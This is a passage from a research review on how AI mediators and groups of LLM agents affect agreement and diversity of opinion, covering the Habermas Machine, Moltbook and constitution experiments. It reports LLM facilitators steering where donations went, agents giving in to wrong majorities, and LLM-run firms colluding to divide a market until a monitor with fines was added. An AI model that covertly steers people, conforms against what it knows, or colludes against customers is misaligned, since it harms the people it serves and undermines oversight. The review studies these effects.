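In the main experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average. Based on a comparison of embeddings, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements, equal to their share of members, and 0.36 in its revised ones. On a scale of support where the majority's opinions averaged 100 and the minority's 0, these weights would put the first statement at 71 and the revised one at 64.

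Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority objects, and the revision then accommodates those objections. In a further experiment, some groups ranked revised statements from a machine that had been given their critiques above statements from one that hadn't, which supports the idea that critiques matter.

The members' own opinions nevertheless drifted towards the majority. Depending on the cohort, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

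This gap understates how much more likely minority members were to cross over, because majorities have more members to lose. Random changes of mind would have enlarged the minority more often than the majority. In a group of five, a 29 per cent minority is about 1.5 people and the majority is about 3.5. If each gain came from one person crossing over, the majority gained someone from a pool of 1.5 people in about 30 per cent of rounds, and the minority gained someone from a pool of 3.5 in about 23 per cent. On that rough estimate, a minority member was about three times as likely to cross over as a majority member.

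Part of the explanation is that a text can give the minority more weight than its share of the group and still be on the majority's side. For example, suppose three members are at +2 and two are at −1 on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). A text that gives the minority a weight of 0.5, more than its 40 per cent share, is at +0.5, halfway between the two sides. If all five members move 80 per cent of the way to the text, the majority ends at +0.8 and the minority at +0.2. Both sides have moved 1.2 points, but the vote has changed from three to two in favour to five to nil.

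That can't be the whole explanation, because members' average ratings also shifted towards the majority's position. If everyone had moved the same proportion of the way towards a text that favoured the minority, the average would have shifted slightly towards the minority, as in the example, where it falls from 0.8 to 0.56. Minority members must therefore have moved more readily than majority members.

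Groups may have drifted towards the majority because the statement showed minority members that they were outnumbered, because those members held their views less firmly, or because the majority had better arguments. Tessler and colleagues ruled out, as far as they could, that members moved because they had read too many statements leaning towards the majority, because groups that saw more of them didn't drift significantly further. They infer that the content of the statements changed people's minds, but their test can't show whether people were persuaded by an argument or influenced by learning what most people think.

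*Beyond Polarization* (2026) explains that two kinds of convergence are difficult to tell apart because both can produce the same final spread of opinion. In one, every participant moves the same proportion of the way towards the group's average, and the most sceptical member remains the most sceptical. In the other, people reconsider, and some sceptics become supporters while some supporters become sceptics. The 8-point rise in agreement in the Habermas Machine's results does not show which kind occurred, but the results contain some of the second kind, since minorities grew in at least a fifth of the rounds that began with a disagreement.

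People can also become more moderate when there is no majority to follow. In experiments with 5,000 participants, *Beyond argumentation* found that extreme positions on a gun regulation concerning mental health became more moderate when an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their views. If people move towards the centre after talking to an AI, that is therefore weak evidence of conformity unless the study has a condition without a group.

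### A facilitator in a live discussion

Most meetings are conversations, and an AI that takes part in one has different ways of influencing it. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, ran two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real donations worth $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes and privately divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

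The first study compared facilitators built on three LLMs. The second compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. One kind mainly summarised the discussion, while the other followed a set of principles and intervened when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or someone gave no reasons. Neither kind improved consensus significantly.

This result is only limited evidence against AI mediation. The median group already scored 91.1 on a consensus scale from 0 to 100 after the first discussion, which left little for a facilitator to improve. The groups also had a strong incentive to agree. Still, the study shows that people who can talk to one another may converge without any AI. The Habermas Machine experiments couldn't show this because people in their comparison group didn't talk to one another.

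The facilitators did change where the money went. Compared with members of groups without a facilitator, members of groups with the principles-guided facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget, and those with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Each charity receives a third of the budget on average, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues didn't design the study to look for such effects and describe the analysis as exploratory. But chance would rarely produce differences this large, even with nine charities and two facilitators to compare.

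They suspect from the transcripts that the facilitators steered groups by repeating people's proposals. If one member wants to give a charity 35 per cent, another 40 and the third 5, a facilitator that restates all three figures makes the 5 per cent proposal more prominent than it would otherwise be. The group may then treat it as a serious option and settle on 20. This steering pulls a group towards an outlier rather than the majority. It could protect a lone dissenter, or reward anyone who opens with an extreme demand.

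Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't show more equal participation. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in how many messages each member sent, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-guided one. These differences are too small to indicate any consistent change. The three members together sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per round instead of 15.

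Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, since message counts are a crude measure of whether a group listened to someone. A quiet member may have good reason to feel included if the facilitator repeats their only suggestion to everyone. The warning is more convincing when considered alongside the steering. Participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the outcome, so their satisfaction would not have alerted anyone to the problem.

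People can also take part more while feeling less included. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested tools for helping outnumbered members in groups where some people had more power than others. In an experiment with 96 participants, AI-mediated messaging made minority members more engaged, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI instead generated its own counterarguments, discussions became more balanced and satisfaction rose, possibly because a counterargument from the AI doesn't expose any member as the person who disagrees.

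### When AI suggests what to say

An AI can also influence a group by helping its members write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 557 people across 60 online sessions discussed controversial political topics in groups of two to four. After each three-minute discussion, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Nobody asked them to reach agreement.

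In a third of the sessions, participants wrote without help. In another third, an LLM suggested messages that expressed the participant's own position, which Huq and colleagues call individual assistance. In the rest, the suggestions also took account of the other members' views (relational assistance). Participants could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

The researchers measured sorting with assortativity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when people share groups with those who think like them. Assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 with relational assistance, a significant difference from the sessions without help. With individual assistance, it didn't differ significantly from those sessions, but the average opinions of different groups grew further apart than they did without help.

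Participants changed their stated position in only 6.4 per cent of cases, so neither kind of assistance can have changed the overall diversity of opinion much. About a third of participants changed groups after each round in all three conditions, but the AI affected which groups they joined. Relational suggestions were warmer in tone, and people who sent many friendly messages tended to end up in groups whose members disagreed with them more.

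Relational assistance therefore preserved more differences within groups, where Mill wanted people to encounter them. Individual assistance increased the differences between groups, which Kukathas could accept as long as people remained free to move. The two versions used the same model and differed only in their instructions, so it would be misleading to ask whether AI writing help in general makes groups more alike.

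Expression may have become more uniform even though opinions didn't. The LLM wrote 45 per cent of messages when participants had individual assistance and 37 per cent when they had relational assistance, and participants sent 96 per cent of the suggestions they used unchanged. They also wrote about a quarter fewer messages of their own. Those who relied most on the suggestions sent the most messages, so the most active participants often contributed the least of their own wording.

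### What happens to minority opinions in a summary

The Habermas Machine worked with groups of about five people, each of whom could object to its draft. Governments and citizens' assemblies may want an LLM to summarise comments from hundreds or thousands of people, who don't see the summary before officials do. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on this task and found that they represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

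The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, and had 4,500 other people each write an opinion and judge how well a summary represented it. They used those judgements to train a smaller model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents an individual opinion. They then gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each respondent whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

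Every model represented respondents who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, regardless of what the people who wrote them believed about them. For most models, these opinions scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When they instead divided the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group can't explain the result.

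The two methods found largely different people, with an overlap below 10 per cent. Many who thought they were in a minority had fairly ordinary opinions but expressed them hesitantly, for example by saying they needed more data. People with unusual opinions, such as someone who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race, often didn't know their opinions were unusual. A summary can therefore neglect people because they are unsure of themselves or because nobody else made their argument, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

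The gaps are modest, and the scoring model is an imperfect substitute for human readers. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's judgements, which was much better than the general-purpose LLMs achieved but leaves plenty of room for error. A hesitant opinion might also score low because it is hard to tell whether any summary represents it.

Even so, the result is consistent with how the Habermas Machine's drafts changed. Its first statements gave minorities no more weight than their share of the group, and only the revisions, written after members had objected, gave them more. A summary that nobody can criticise doesn't go through that revision.

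Proportional treatment also becomes less useful to a minority as the number of participants grows. The machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators. A proportional share of that is about 37 words for a minority of 29 per cent, but about one word for a group that makes up 1 per cent of a thousand participants. An official who wants to know about rare objections needs a longer text or a slate of several statements, because a short statement has no room for them even if it is proportional.

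### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Several critics object more to the machine's goal than to its results. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, says Volpe's main concern is that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another. Habermas thought participants must be open to agreement for a discussion to be more than a contest of strategies, but he didn't think a discussion had failed if it ended without agreement.

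Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, develops this into a detailed criticism of the design. Habermas argued that people form their political preferences partly by defending them to others who disagree. But the machine's participants write opinions and rate texts alone, and software does everything in between. The procedure also holds an election among candidate statements, so it always produces a winner, even if the members' positions are irreconcilable.

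Participants' positions did change, and in some rounds the minority grew, which counts against Palomo Hernández's charge that the machine treats preferences as something people form outside the process. His complaint that it adds up everyone's satisfaction in a utilitarian way applies mainly to a 2022 predecessor, since the later version counts rankings. The charge that the members never argue with one another is harder to dispute. The resulting agreement would probably fail Mill's test, because a participant who reads only the machine's synthesis has not heard an opponent make their own case.

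In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values. He adds that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. A "consensus machine" may find wording everyone can accept without addressing the underlying conflict. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism to politics more broadly in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. According to Zaghouani, they think treating democratic problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them and sidelines the organisations that connect citizens to government. Mouffe would probably agree, since she wants institutions to keep conflict open.

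Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a group statement can express more than one view, and that people may endorse it because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". For example, a statement might say that most members would lower the voting age but that some think 16-year-olds lack the experience to vote. All five members could endorse that statement without changing their minds, so the group would keep its diversity of opinion.

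The reply shows that high endorsement is compatible with lasting disagreement, but it doesn't explain all of the experiments' results. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. They would have had less reason to say that if they saw the statement only as a fair record of a dispute, though some may have said it just because they found the statement better written than their own paragraph.

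Endorsement scores can't show whether a statement records a disagreement or hides it. A vague sentence about "balancing the interests of young people and society" might win as many endorsements as a statement that describes both sides. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing each statement to people who hadn't taken part and asking them what the minority had objected to. If these readers couldn't say, the statement hid the disagreement.

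## Do groups of AI agents converge even when nobody enforces a rule?

AI agents often become more alike even without rules or punishment. In most laboratory experiments, agents that start from different positions move towards agreement as they talk. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, mostly kept their differences, probably because they hardly responded to one another.

Measuring a rule's effect on a group requires knowing how much the group would converge without it. Suppose the entropy of ten agents' behaviour falls from 2 bits to 0.9 under a constitution. If it falls from 2 bits to 1.2 in ten similar agents without one, the constitution accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.1 bits lost. Agents can also diverge when the influence being measured is absent. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), discussion reduced disagreement in every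 population of agents, though by very different amounts. But when GPT-4.1 agents saw no statements from their peers, the spread of their opinions grew from 0.47 to 0.60, so a before-and-after comparison would understate how much discussion had narrowed that population's opinions.

### Alike before they talk

A group of agents can look uniform without having converged. *The Deliberative Deficit*, the source of the earlier figures on how far human groups converge, also tested groups of five LLM agents on the same citizens' assembly topics. Before any discussion, the average distance between the agents' survey answers was about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure of 18.8. Discussion then moved the agents slightly further apart, by 0.3 to 0.4. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5.

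Personas can give agents the variety they otherwise lack. In a pilot of 60 discussions, giving agents value profiles based on real participants' answers raised the starting distance between them to 27.7, well above that between people. Discussion brought their views of the relevant considerations closer together but didn't significantly change how much they agreed on policy.

Other experiments have found much stronger convergence. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), disagreement shrank by a roughly constant proportion each round, and the consensus depended heavily on biases the model had acquired in training. These biases make persuasion hard to identify because, as *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) points out, a population may move to one side because an agent argued well or because the model already leaned that way.

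### Facts lost in discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human judges had split, and 1,044 news stories on contested public issues. GPT-5 broke each one into short factual statements and marked those that could change someone's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial stance, yes or no, on a question such as whether the Reddit poster was in the wrong. The agents in each group, all built on the same model, then discussed the question for three rounds.

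The agents' stances converged, and facts dropped out of the discussion. By the third round, between 22 and 72 per cent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read which. Some facts might have disappeared anyway, so Wan and colleagues also ran three rounds without interaction. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19 per cent of the critical facts in that control and 68 per cent in full discussion, so about 49 percentage points of the loss can be attributed to discussion.

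The groups also tended to end up with the model's own opinion. When Wan and colleagues put each question directly to the model, its answer matched the group's majority stance in 59 to 76 per cent of cases. On a yes-or-no question, the two would match about half the time by chance, so the tendency is real but moderate.

Discussion sometimes produced wrong answers too. Wan and colleagues selected uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and groups of agents then got 19.2 per cent of them wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm from discussion, because the single model might also have got a few of these cases wrong if asked again.

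Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their stances varied but did little to preserve facts. In news discussions, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the critical facts, while a mix of three GPT versions kept 36 per cent. The first group may have kept more mainly because it contained less GPT, rather than because it combined models from different companies. Groups made up of just one of its three models, in which every agent could read every other, had kept 32, 65 and 72 per cent, an average of 56, which is only slightly below the mixed group's 60.

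### Agreement without persuasion

Human groups also reach agreement, so a fair comparison needs people and agents who start with the same views. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 real discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent stood in for one participant and began with that participant's first answer.

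About a fifth of the human participants never posted, so the rate of agreement among human groups depends on how silent members are counted. Full consensus was reached by 24 per cent of groups if a silent member's earlier answer counted, and by 57 per cent if only active members' answers did. The agents almost never stayed silent, so the best comparison is with the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51 per cent of which reached consensus. The agents, all built on one DeepSeek model, reached consensus in 85 per cent of replays in the model's chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode.

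Groups in the two modes agreed for different reasons. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, chat-mode groups reached full agreement only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when they could read one another, so most of their consensus came from discussion. Reasoning-mode groups reached full agreement 91 per cent of the time without messages and 100 per cent with them. They rarely needed discussion because copies of one model tend to solve a puzzle in the same way. After Shao relabelled the cards with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12 to 74 per cent.

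Agents that give way to others may change only what they say. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested four models with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. The most resistant model gave in 8 per cent of the time, and the least resistant, Llama 3.1, gave in 90 per cent of the time.

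Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity with the Jacobian lens, which translates it into the words a model is close to producing. They measured how often the original intermediate step, such as Spain, was among the top 100 candidates when an agent repeated the majority's answer, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. Among agents that had given in, the difference was 0.85, 0.24 and 0.22 for three of the models, and a negligible 0.03 for Llama. When the researchers hid the agents' earlier answers from them, the difference was at least 0.25 for all four models.

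Many agents therefore still represented the premise of an answer they had abandoned. Ni and Zou note that this doesn't amount to belief, since a model can work out the premise again from the question. But in the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. Artificially strengthening it brought back the original answer in up to 41 per cent of cases for the smaller model, compared with 8 per cent when strengthening an unrelated name.

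This may explain why the experiments disagree about convergence. Wan and colleagues inferred each agent's stance from what it wrote in the discussion, whereas *The Deliberative Deficit* used a separate survey afterwards. If agents sometimes adopt the majority's words without changing their views much, public statements will converge more than survey answers do.

A small detail of the set-up can also change how much agents conform. The model that had given in 8 per cent of the time gave in 89 per cent of the time when its own earlier answer was hidden. The same change lowered Llama's rate from 90 to 71 per cent.

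### More agents, different outcomes

The size of a group can determine both whether it converges and what it converges on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick one of two words, and both gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Nearly all populations settled on a single word, as expected in a game that rewards matching, but which word they chose was much harder to predict.

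Flint and colleagues compared the initial preferences of four models with the choices of populations, using eleven pairs of words. Populations often exaggerated a preference that individual agents already had, but they could also create a new one. Individual agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but this preference reversed in groups of six or more.

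As groups grew, chance had less effect on which word they chose. Above a certain size, every population of the same model that reached consensus on a pair of words chose the same one. This threshold was 2 agents for one of Llama's pairs and about 10,000 for one of Qwen's. Growth can therefore remove differences between groups as well as within them. If small groups choose "her" 60 per cent of the time, the entropy across groups is 0.97 bits, but if large groups always choose it, the entropy is zero.

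The largest populations were simulated from each model's measured response probabilities, and most real tasks offer more than two options. Collective bias also grew with population size when agents gave short reasons for their choices, although Flint and colleagues haven't yet established whether reversals occur in that version too. Even so, a trial with five agents may not reliably predict how five hundred will behave.

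### Did Moltbook's agents develop norms?

On Moltbook, researchers can look for convergence outside the laboratory, among agents that belong to many owners. Two studies of its first weeks reached opposite conclusions about norms. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, concluded that agents converge on the norms of their communities and enforce them. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms".

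| | Feng and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 28 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Data | 1.0 million posts, 3.2 million comments | 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments |
| Sign that a community has its own ways | A recurring kind of post | A focus on few topics |
| Communities that show it | 130 of 189 | 12 of 863 |
| Sign of enforcement | Posts that complain about spam | Downvotes, reputation scores and disagreement in replies |
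| Result | 305 complaints among 886 posts about the spam | 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments; 0.01% of replies in conflict with what they answer |

The periods overlap heavily, but the data don't fully match. Feng and colleagues count 356,389 posts from a scheme for minting digital tokens on 9 February alone, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report a surge to 148,897 posts of all kinds per day on 11 and 12 February. Still, the different definitions explain most of the disagreement.

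Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts by their embeddings and asked an LLM whether ten typical posts from each group showed a clear norm. This procedure finds repeated behaviour, but a norm also requires members to expect that behaviour from one another. Copies of a model following similar prompts could all fill in the same template without any such expectation.

The complaints are better evidence. Agents in communities with nothing to do with cryptocurrency objected to the token posts, and of the 60 communities that discussed the flood but were not hit by it, half produced at least one complaint. But there were almost 600,000 token posts, 57 per cent of the dataset, and about one complaint for every 2,000 of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues' measures would have missed these complaints, because the agents published them as separate posts instead of downvoting the spam or arguing in the comments.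 Both studies can therefore be right. Some agents said that a standard had been broken, as others did with the risky instructions described in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, but hardly any penalised whoever broke it.

Agents can also object to spam without becoming more alike. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of Moltbook's posts settled within days, while individual posts stayed as different from one another as before. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. After an agent commented on a post, its later writing was no more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day.

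Feng and colleagues found that 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts less like their stated persona after their most upvoted post than before it. However, agents in the same dataset also drifted from their personas over their first week regardless of votes, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate this drift from any effect of upvotes. Li and colleagues compared agents' responses to votes with the result expected if the votes were shuffled at random, and found no difference. Their test of whether approval steers what agents write about is the more convincing one.

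Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the agents' behaviour to a checklist that the agents fetched from the site every 30 minutes. They identified six changes in archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after each one. When the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The agents' vocabulary, tone and self-descriptions remained uniform through all six changes, so Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the underlying models.

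Some of these comparisons show why a control matters. After the site told agents on 14 February to stop promoting cryptocurrency in its main community, cryptocurrency's share of the posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. The daily number of such posts fell by 83 per cent, but the total number of posts was also falling, and the large wave of token posts had come only days before the announcement.

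Moltbook is a weak test of whether interaction makes agents alike, because its agents interacted so little. More than nine in ten authors never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3 per cent of agent pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Some of the variety may also have come from humans, since checks on who was operating an account were weak or absent, according to early reports cited in *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

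### The case that interaction widens diversity

*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents left to interact freely will diverge, and could produce ideas beyond the range of human variety. In one of the small experiments supporting this position, ten identical agents built on Claude 2.1 spent 30 rounds at a virtual cocktail party, choosing their own partners and topics. They increasingly returned to the same partners. Conversations between pairs who met more than five times moved away from the average of all conversations, while those between other pairs moved towards it.

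In a second experiment, agents wrote sentences containing seven unrelated words. The variance of the sentences' embeddings was 0.078 when a single agent answered repeatedly, 0.091 when agents from the party chose their own partners, and 0.110 when the researchers paired agents who were far apart in the party's network. The difference between the single agent and the self-chosen pairs could easily be chance (p = 0.254). Variance rose significantly only when the researchers, who were outside the group, chose the pairs (p = 0.001).

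Later work supports part of the argument. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in idea-generating groups mainly to how the agents are connected, not to the models' shortcomings. It also finds that groups dominated by authority figures produce less varied ideas than groups of juniors. Flint and colleagues' populations developed preferences that no individual agent had, much as Lai and colleagues predicted, but the large populations all developed the same preference. Posts on Moltbook stayed varied, though apparently not because the agents influenced one another.

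Lai and colleagues' agents could also choose whom to spend time with at the party and had nothing to settle, whereas Wan's and Shao's agents had a common question to answer. Free choice of partners and an open-ended task may allow agents to diverge. If so, agents will converge more when a governing system asks them for a joint decision than when it leaves them to their own projects, whatever its rules are.

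### What a fair test of enforcement needs

A fair test runs the same models on the same task with and without the rule, and randomly assigns groups to each condition. It should also separate the effect of reading a rule from the effect of sanctions, since LLM agents may follow an instruction that nobody enforces. The numbers below are invented and assume that every group starts at 2 bits.

| Condition | Entropy at the end |
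|---|---|
| Agents work alone, no rule | 1.7 bits |
| Agents interact, no rule | 1.2 bits |
| Agents interact, rule in the prompt, no sanctions | 1.0 bits |
| Agents interact, rule in the prompt, sanctions for breaches | 0.9 bits |

Comparing all the conditions lets us attribute 0.3 of the 1.1 bits lost in the last condition to what the agents do on their own, 0.5 to interaction, 0.2 to the text of the rule and 0.1 to the sanctions. A researcher who ran only the last condition might attribute the whole loss to strict enforcement.

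The conditions must also match in other ways. Agents should see the same amount of their own history in each condition, given Ni and Zou's results, and the groups should be the same size, given the results of Flint and colleagues. Preferably, researchers would repeat the comparison at several group sizes. Groups without the rule could receive an irrelevant text of the same length, in case a longer prompt changes behaviour by itself. Researchers should measure the variety of permitted conduct separately, because an effective ban removes the forbidden kinds by definition. They also need many groups in each condition, since ten agents that have read one another's messages are closer to one observation than to ten.

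## What happens when AI agents live under a constitution or sanctions?

A written constitution can make AI agents act much more alike even if nobody enforces it. Sanctions have less predictable effects. In one experiment they made competing firms more similar, which benefited customers. In another, AI models differed more under a small fine than under no fine or a large one. Most of the five experiments discussed here report enough detail to calculate diversity, though none was designed to measure it.

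### The most varied society was the one that collapsed

In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, six LLM agents share a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn, such as gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. An attack has a 25 per cent chance of eliminating its target. Agents have an incentive to use violence because the Overseer removes the lowest contributor every ten turns, so an agent can survive by holding a rival back.

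Kumar and colleagues gave each society a stability score:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P is the share of the two projects that the agents complete, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the amount of conflict, from 0 to 1. A negative result counts as zero. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so S can't exceed 0.6.

They compared four constitutions and ran each one ten times. The first, an adversarial one, told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. The second told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third from a full description of the game. The fourth came from an evolutionary search, in which an LLM repeatedly rewrote constitutions and the search favoured those whose societies scored best. The entropy column below applies the earlier formula to the four kinds of action, so its maximum is 2 bits.

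| Constitution | Productive | Aggressive | Social | Idle | Entropy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 37.5% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 18.7% | 1.85 bits | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 24.8% | 0% | 62.2% | 13.0% | 1.31 bits | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 36.7% | 0.6% | 54.7% | 7.8% | 1.34 bits | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 84.1% | 0% | 0.9% | 15.0% | 0.68 bits | 0.556 |

For the evolved constitution, productive actions contribute 0.21 bits, social actions 0.06 and idleness 0.41. The adversarial society had by far the most varied behaviour, and none of its members survived.

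Much of that variety came from attacks and thefts. Without them, the adversarial society's actions have an entropy of 1.40 bits, only slightly above the 1.31 bits for the peaceful agents under "helpful, harmless, honest".

The further fall from 1.31 to 0.68 bits has a different cause, since neither of those two societies was violent. The evolved constitution prescribes particular actions. Its first rule is to deposit any needed resource immediately, and another allows a broadcast only from a square with at least two needed resources. These rules are closer to Hayek's example of orders telling people where to drive than to his example of the Highway Code.

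The extra uniformity was productive. Agents completed 91 per cent of the projects under the evolved constitution, 30 per cent under "helpful, harmless, honest" and 26 per cent in the adversarial society. The agents under "helpful, harmless, honest" talked too much. One that was carrying wood, for example, spent its turn announcing that it was about to deposit it. In one run under the evolved constitution, the whole society sent only three messages in 40 turns.

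But the game gives agents an unusually strong reason not to talk, because sending a message uses up their whole turn. Kumar and colleagues also asked the LLM that revised the constitutions to consider whether agents were wasting turns. Their score didn't reward variety or discussion, so it gave the search no basis for preserving either. Agents in a society that sends only three messages have almost no way to express dissent, and losing that ability wouldn't lower the society's score.

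Someone who valued variety might still choose the evolved constitution in this game. If the formula for S included entropy as a share of its 2-bit maximum, that term would need a weight of about 0.98, almost twice the weight of productivity, for the less productive "helpful, harmless, honest" society to match the evolved constitution's score.

The entropy figures are rough and describe only the group as a whole. An appendix to the paper gives a lower social share for the helpful agents, between 42 and 45 per cent, which would raise their entropy to about 1.4 bits without changing the order. Kumar and colleagues did not run a society without a constitution, so some of the uniformity may have developed even without rules.

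Separate societies also became more alike. Stability scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 across the ten runs under "helpful, harmless, honest", but only from 0.55 to 0.57 under the evolved constitution. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since no society could score above 0.6.

The search for constitutions may have benefited from diversity. Kumar and colleagues sometimes evolved constitutions in three separate populations that occasionally exchanged their best members. The two searches that did this reached scores of 0.577 and 0.530. Three searches with a single population reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255, and the worst of them got stuck on rules that produced constant messaging. This resembles Mill's case for experiments of living, with constitutions in place of people. But five searches are too few to prove much, and one single-population search beat one of the three-population searches.

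### When differences between members are a sign of collusion

In a market, members may differ from one another because they are breaking the rules. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two LLM agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products. They couldn't communicate, but they could divide the products between them so that each had a monopoly on one.

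This experiment was designed to replicate a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which firms have an incentive to divide the market because they earn more that way than by competing. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product and earns $1,800 a round, while customers get fewer units and pay $70 for each.

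The entropy of the market's total output can't detect this, because the two products have equal shares in both cases and the entropy is 1 bit either way. The method described earlier for finding differences between members subtracts the average entropy of each firm's own output from that total. It gives 0.05 bits for the competing firms and 1 bit for the cartel, which is the highest possible diversity score.

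Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, running each 90 times. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a constitution that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices. In the third, a program monitored public market data for signs of collusion, such as specialisation and simultaneous changes in output. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of a round's profits, and could suspend a firm as a last resort. Firms could recover their standing by behaving competitively for a few rounds.

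| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The specialisation figures are for the more specialised firm in each run. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models tested. The written prohibition had little effect on average, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60. One reason may be that the constitution also instructed firms to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, and an agent could easily have seen dividing the market as the way to do that.

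Strict enforcement therefore made each firm's own production more varied and the two firms more alike. In this case, the rule was meant to reduce the differences between members.

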